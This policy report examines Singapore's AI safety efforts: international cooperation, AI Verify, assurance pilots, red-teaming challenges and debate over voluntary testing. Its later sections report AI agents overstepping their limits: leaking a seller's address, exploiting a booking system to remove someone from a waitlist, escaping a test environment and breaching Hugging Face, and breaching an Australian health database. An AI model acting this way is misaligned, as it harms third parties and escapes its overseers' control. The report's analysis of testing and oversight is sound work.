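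The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). Its ten members stayed the same. The joint exercises had always been about methods of measurement, so the change was smaller than the new name suggests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agree on, including that others should be able to repeat an evaluation and that testers should consider different languages and cultures. Singapore had spent two exercises on this last point. Members had not agreed on what information evaluators should share, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The UK planned to produce more detailed guidance during 2026.

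There is little published evidence of bilateral work between the UK and Singapore. Singapore AISI describes two-way projects with Japan, Canada and South Korea, but none with the UK. In the small Korean project, the two institutes gave agents 12 realistic office and customer service tasks, and Singapore AISI reports that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data. The UK renewed its partnership with Canada in October 2026, with plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The UK does not appear to have announced anything similar with Singapore.

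This may mean less than it seems. The memorandum may still be in effect, and the institutes have good reasons to keep some exchanges confidential, especially those about cyberattacks. But confidential work can't count as evidence of success either.

Singapore has meanwhile made agreements directly with developers. On 12 June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Microsoft on ways to test frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with the Singapore government to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The UK already had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with its institute, according to UK AISI's review of its year. Such agreements may be more valuable to Singapore than another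 joint exercise if they bring access to models that the public can't yet use.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's main research contribution is a document it produced with scientists from many countries, not with the UK in particular. On 26 April 2025 it hosted more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments to agree on priorities for technical research on AI safety. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025), has 88 authors. It divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Risk assessment includes problems that the institutes kept running into, such as how to get a measurement that others can trust.

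The Consensus has authors from Chinese as well as American institutions. China is not a member of the International Network, so the Consensus includes scientists whom the joint tests do not. But it is easier to agree on, because a list of research questions does not oblige any government or company to act.

Singapore convened a second meeting from 17 to 19 May 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives three reasons for updating the Singapore Consensus: models had improved, agents were expected to spread, and misuse, including scams and cyberattacks, was growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore gives more attention to agents. The meeting also discussed how companies should manage the risks of developing and deploying agents.

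This research depends on funding. Teo told the 2026 meeting that there had been offers to fund projects prioritised through the Consensus, which she hoped would turn dialogue into action. She did not name the funders or give an amount.

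## How do AI Verify and Singapore's assurance schemes work, and is voluntary testing enough?

At home, Singapore relies mostly on voluntary testing and written guidance to make AI safer. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, launched the oldest testing scheme, AI Verify, on 25 May 2022, about a year and a half before the Bletchley summit. A company can use it to test its own AI system and show others the results. IMDA has since added schemes for generative AI and AI agents. These schemes help companies find faults in business software while nobody is sure what the right tests are. They offer much less protection against dangerous frontier models or companies that choose not to test.

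### What AI Verify tests

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has eleven principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. Under each one, a company works through desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and evidence that the processes exist. In one example, the outcome is that users know what they need to know about a system's purpose, limits and risks. One process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. For each process, the company answers yes, no or not applicable. The current version has 106 process checks, of which 17 are about safety and only one is about explainability.

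The software also runs technical tests on the model itself, since a well-documented model can still be unfair. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists three tests, for fairness, explainability and robustness. Roughly, they measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, which inputs drive its decisions, and how well it copes with altered data. The Foundation's *How It Works* describes these as black-box tests, in which the company loads its model and some data, and the software analyses the outputs without examining the model's inner workings. The standard report has only process checks for the other eight principles.

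In Paris, Teo gave the example of a bank that uses AI to approve credit. A customer wants to know that the system is not biased against people like her. A technical test might compare how often the model turns down men and women with similar finances, while a process check might examine whether the bank recorded why it chose that measure of fairness.

At the end, the company receives a report with charts of the test results and a summary of the process checks. It can use a template or design the report page by page. MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* stated in 2022 that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and only validates what developers claim about their own systems. AI Verify also doesn't guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. There is no pass mark, so the bank decides how large a gap between groups is acceptable,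 and a customer who hears only that it "used AI Verify" learns very little about the system.

In June 2023 IMDA made the code public and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop it further. Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, named IBM, Google and Microsoft among the members and said that AI Verify had attracted interest from over 50 companies. Interest is a weak measure of uptake, since a company can be interested without ever finishing a test. Google and Microsoft were also among the companies IMDA had consulted on the framework. Involving them probably made it more practical, but it is a poor way to design a check on them.

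### Generative AI and agents

The 2023 software could test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, but not large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models answer in free text, and often there is no single correct answer. The foundation built a second tool, Project Moonshot, to test them. According to AI Verify Foundation (2024), Moonshot runs a language model against benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for safety and ability, carries out automated red teaming, and produces a standardised report. An update in May 2025 extended the process checks to generative AI.

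A company still has to decide which tests its product needs. IMDA's starter kit, released for public consultation in mid-2025, offers voluntary guidance on this. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the first version covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to deliberate attack.

The Model AI Governance Frameworks cover how an organisation should manage its AI, with testing as only one part. Singapore published the first in 2019 and one for AI agents in January 2026, which it updated that May. MDDI (2026) summarised the agent framework for parliament on 6 May. Under this framework, organisations should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, so they should identify the points at which a person must approve the next step. They should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent,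 what it can do and which data it can reach.

In October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers should examine everything an agent did during a task as well as the final output. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports a case cited by IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, in which an agent handling an online sale gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A tester who checked only whether the agent had arranged a sale could have missed the problem.

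### The two schemes Teo presented in Paris

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Teo announced in February 2025, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, the UK and the US. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. The test had to cover the whole application, not just its language model. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* counts 12 applications for internal users and five for external users. In 12 of the 17 cases, a person checked the AI's work as part of the normal process.

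One pairing matched the testing firm SoftServe with Changi General Hospital, for a tool that summarises medical reports. The main risk is that a summary might invent or omit a finding and a doctor might rely on it, so the hospital can tolerate far fewer mistakes than an internal helpdesk using the same model could. A general benchmark would be a poor measure of this risk, because it would not contain the hospital's kind of reports or reflect how serious each error would be. A useful test needs realistic reports, including awkward ones, and people with medical knowledge to judge the summaries.

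Across the pilot, testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in applications open to the public. They mostly built test data for the particular use, and relied on human reviewers and other AI models to mark the answers. The foundation concluded that AI judges are necessary at scale but need careful checking against human judgement. This is consistent with the errors that Singapore's AI safety institute found in its joint tests. The foundation also recommended testing the steps inside an application, since the final answer may not show where something went wrong.

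AI Verify Foundation's list of pairings does not name three of the 17 deployers, and a fourth, the drug company MSD, kept its use case confidential. Allowing this may have been necessary to get companies to take part, but it shows how much a voluntary scheme leaves up to them.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, continues the pairing. The government bodies don't charge for guidance or introductions, but the testing firm may charge for its work. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* says the government bodies are working towards paying part of those fees, with testing done in Singapore as one criterion for funding. The scheme is industrial policy as well as safety policy. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the agency as both an economic developer and a regulator.

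Participants in the pilot also asked for a way to accredit testers. In October 2026 the foundation announced the first five accredited firms, all of which had been testers in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts 12 months and applies to the firm for particular kinds of test, not to the AI systems it examines. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that an assessment does not cover later changes to a system. That is a serious limit when developers replace their models every few months.

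The second scheme, the AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, tested AI models for cultural stereotypes in English and Asian languages. IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation, ran it in November and December 2024. They first held workshops with participants to identify the three most worrying kinds of bias in each of nine countries. According to Campaign Asia, 54 experts in linguistics, sociology and culture then tested four models in person: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which Singapore's national AI programme developed. More than 300 others took part online.

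The in-person group produced 1,335 successful exploits, meaning prompts or conversations that led to a biased answer. The online group submitted 3,104 attempts, of which the organisers confirmed 1,887, or about 61%. A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of bias incidents. This shows that getting a biased answer required no elaborate trick, but it only partly supports Campaign Asia's view that bias surfaces easily in everyday use. The participants were looking for bias, and the 86.1% is a share of the successes, so it does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter a stereotype.

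IMDA ran the challenge again, this time on data leakage from generative AI applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries.

### What application tests leave out

Almost all of this work tests whether a product does its job acceptably in a particular setting. Evaluating a frontier model for dangerous capabilities means testing what harm it could help anyone do, or might do by itself, such as breaking into a computer network. The hospital's summarising tool could pass every relevant test even if the model inside it were capable of a serious cyberattack. The remedies also differ, because a hospital can add a human check or stop using a tool, but only the developer can hold back a model before release.

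The AI Verify Foundation presents its pilot as a correction to a field that concentrated on models and neglected applications. It calls work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient" for reliable applications. That is fair, but testing applications is not sufficient on its own either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. This happened during OpenAI's own tests, so no check on a finished application in Singapore could have prevented it. Singapore's AI safety institute does evaluate models, but it is a public research body and its work puts no duty on developers.

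### The case for guidance first

In MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit* (2025), Teo said the private sector knew much more than the government about which uses of AI would succeed, so the government wanted to hear companies' views and learn which signals they responded to. When an OpenAI executive on the panel raised the difficulty of dealing with different national rules, Teo replied that countries could not always harmonise their standards but should at least make them interoperable. AI Verify's mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is an attempt at interoperability.

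Her second argument is that many existing laws already apply. When the Financial Times asked her in London in November 2024 whether Singapore needed new laws, she answered "yes and no" (MDDI, *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit*, 2024). She said a law against workplace discrimination should cover an algorithm that discriminates against job applicants, because the law need not depend on the technology. Where existing law falls short, she said, the government can fill the gap. Parliament had just done so by making it a crime, during an election, to depict a candidate saying or doing something they had not said or done.

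Her position after Bletchley had been much the same. In *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (Ministry of Communications and Information, 2023), she answered Louis Chua's question about next steps partly by referring him to four earlier replies, including one on whether to establish an AI regulator and another on encouraging companies to join the AI Verify Foundation. She announced no new duties for companies in that reply.

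By February 2026 she had a sharper argument against broad rules. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) said that badly targeted requirements could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. This is probably her best point, because the pilot found that testers had to build most of their tests from scratch and that AI judges made mistakes. If a law had required every company to pass a standard benchmark, many would have passed without making their products any safer.

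The argument from existing law is weaker than it looks, however. A rejected job applicant can't easily complain about a biased algorithm if she doesn't know that one was involved or how it treated other people, and Teo's bank customer has the same problem. A compulsory test would produce the evidence needed to apply the discrimination law.

### The objections in parliament

Members of parliament have repeatedly asked when binding rules will replace voluntary guidance. In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou asked how the ministry would audit AI models available in Singapore for compliance with its governance framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and pointed to its guidelines and to AI Verify, but described no audit. In May Sylvia Lim, of the opposition Workers' Party, asked what would trigger a change from a voluntary code for agents to enforceable standards in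 high-risk sectors. The ministry did not name a trigger, but said it would monitor how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

MDDI (2026) gave its fullest answer to Alex Yeo on 7 July, saying that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. These criteria are sensible, but they set no thresholds, so neither a company nor a citizen could use them to predict when a rule would follow. When Cai asked in August whether requirements would become mandatory for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July reply.

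The government's best answer is its list of targeted laws. MDDI (2025) cited the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act in reply to Andre Low, who had asked for a specific plan to regulate agents. Other targeted laws include the election law and the Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets the police disrupt scams that use AI. A newer online safety law requires services to remove harmful images once someone reports them. These laws are binding, so Singapore's approach to AI is not wholly voluntary. But they deal with particular harms and kinds of content. None of them requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and a company that ignores AI Verify or the agent framework faces no penalty for that alone.

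Teo also expects the market to encourage companies to test. She argued in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that a company able to give high assurance on safety would stand out from its competitors. This incentive should work when a failure would hurt the customer and the customer can understand the test report. It works less well when the failure harms someone else. The seller whose address the agent gave away was not the agent's customer. In another of Ng's examples, an agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone from the waiting list, and that person was not its customer either.

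Teo has nearly made this objection herself. In her February remarks, she compared AI users to people buying a sofa at IKEA, who expect the shop to have tested it. She thought it unreasonable to make users impose safety conditions on their own, and said policymakers must work out where requirements should be mandatory. She also mentioned insurance schemes as a way to give developers better incentives.

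### From seat belts to aviation

Teo has long favoured transport as a comparison for AI safety. In June 2023 she said that brakes, speed limits, seat belts and airbags give road users confidence, and that AI safety mechanisms could do the same. Unlike the speed limits she cited, AI Verify was voluntary. In February 2026 she said that Singapore makes neither Boeing nor Airbus aircraft but has to care how companies build and maintain them, because millions of people pass through its airport. By then she was using the comparison mainly to explain why a country without frontier developers should take part in safety work.

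By September Teo was using the aviation comparison to describe the rules that AI would need. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports a LinkedIn post in which she said that thousands of standards and regulations keep air passengers safe. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. She gave no date and proposed no law, and the immediate steps she listed were more testing, technical capability and practical guidance. Still, aviation is a demanding model, because regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas AI Verify has no pass mark.

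Wong joined the call for mandatory testing later that month, but Teo stressed in her posts of 2 October that no single safeguard would be enough. Chee (2026) reports in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* that Teo called frontier companies' safeguards important but insufficient, because malicious users can download open models and run them without those safeguards. This is also a problem for mandatory testing, since a government can't recall a model that people have already copied. Teo wanted stronger cyberdefences, limits on what AI may do, and more safeguards and human oversight for actions that could have a bigger impact.

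On 6 October Teo told parliament in a written reply that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Members had asked about agents after one from OpenAI breached an Australian government health database. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in her ministry, said the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to the greater autonomy of agents (Elysia Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, Business Times, 2026). His statement was almost identical to the one the ministry had given Andre Low a year earlier, so Teo's language had changed more than the policy had.

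Alex Yam then asked whether developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August but didn't tell the authorities there until weeks later. In AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026), Tan Kiat How said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility but can't wait for others to report an attack. He promised to keep reviewing the reporting rules but did not announce a new duty for developers.

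Any binding requirements may come first from sector regulators rather than a general AI law. The July reply to Yeo said sector guidelines may not be for compliance "at the outset" but give regulators feedback for future policy. The financial regulator has been developing guidelines on managing AI risk, and the health ministry has updated its own for healthcare. Tan Kiat How said regulators already work with operators of critical infrastructure to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told parliament the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). She presented these safeguards and standards as a way to support wider adoption.
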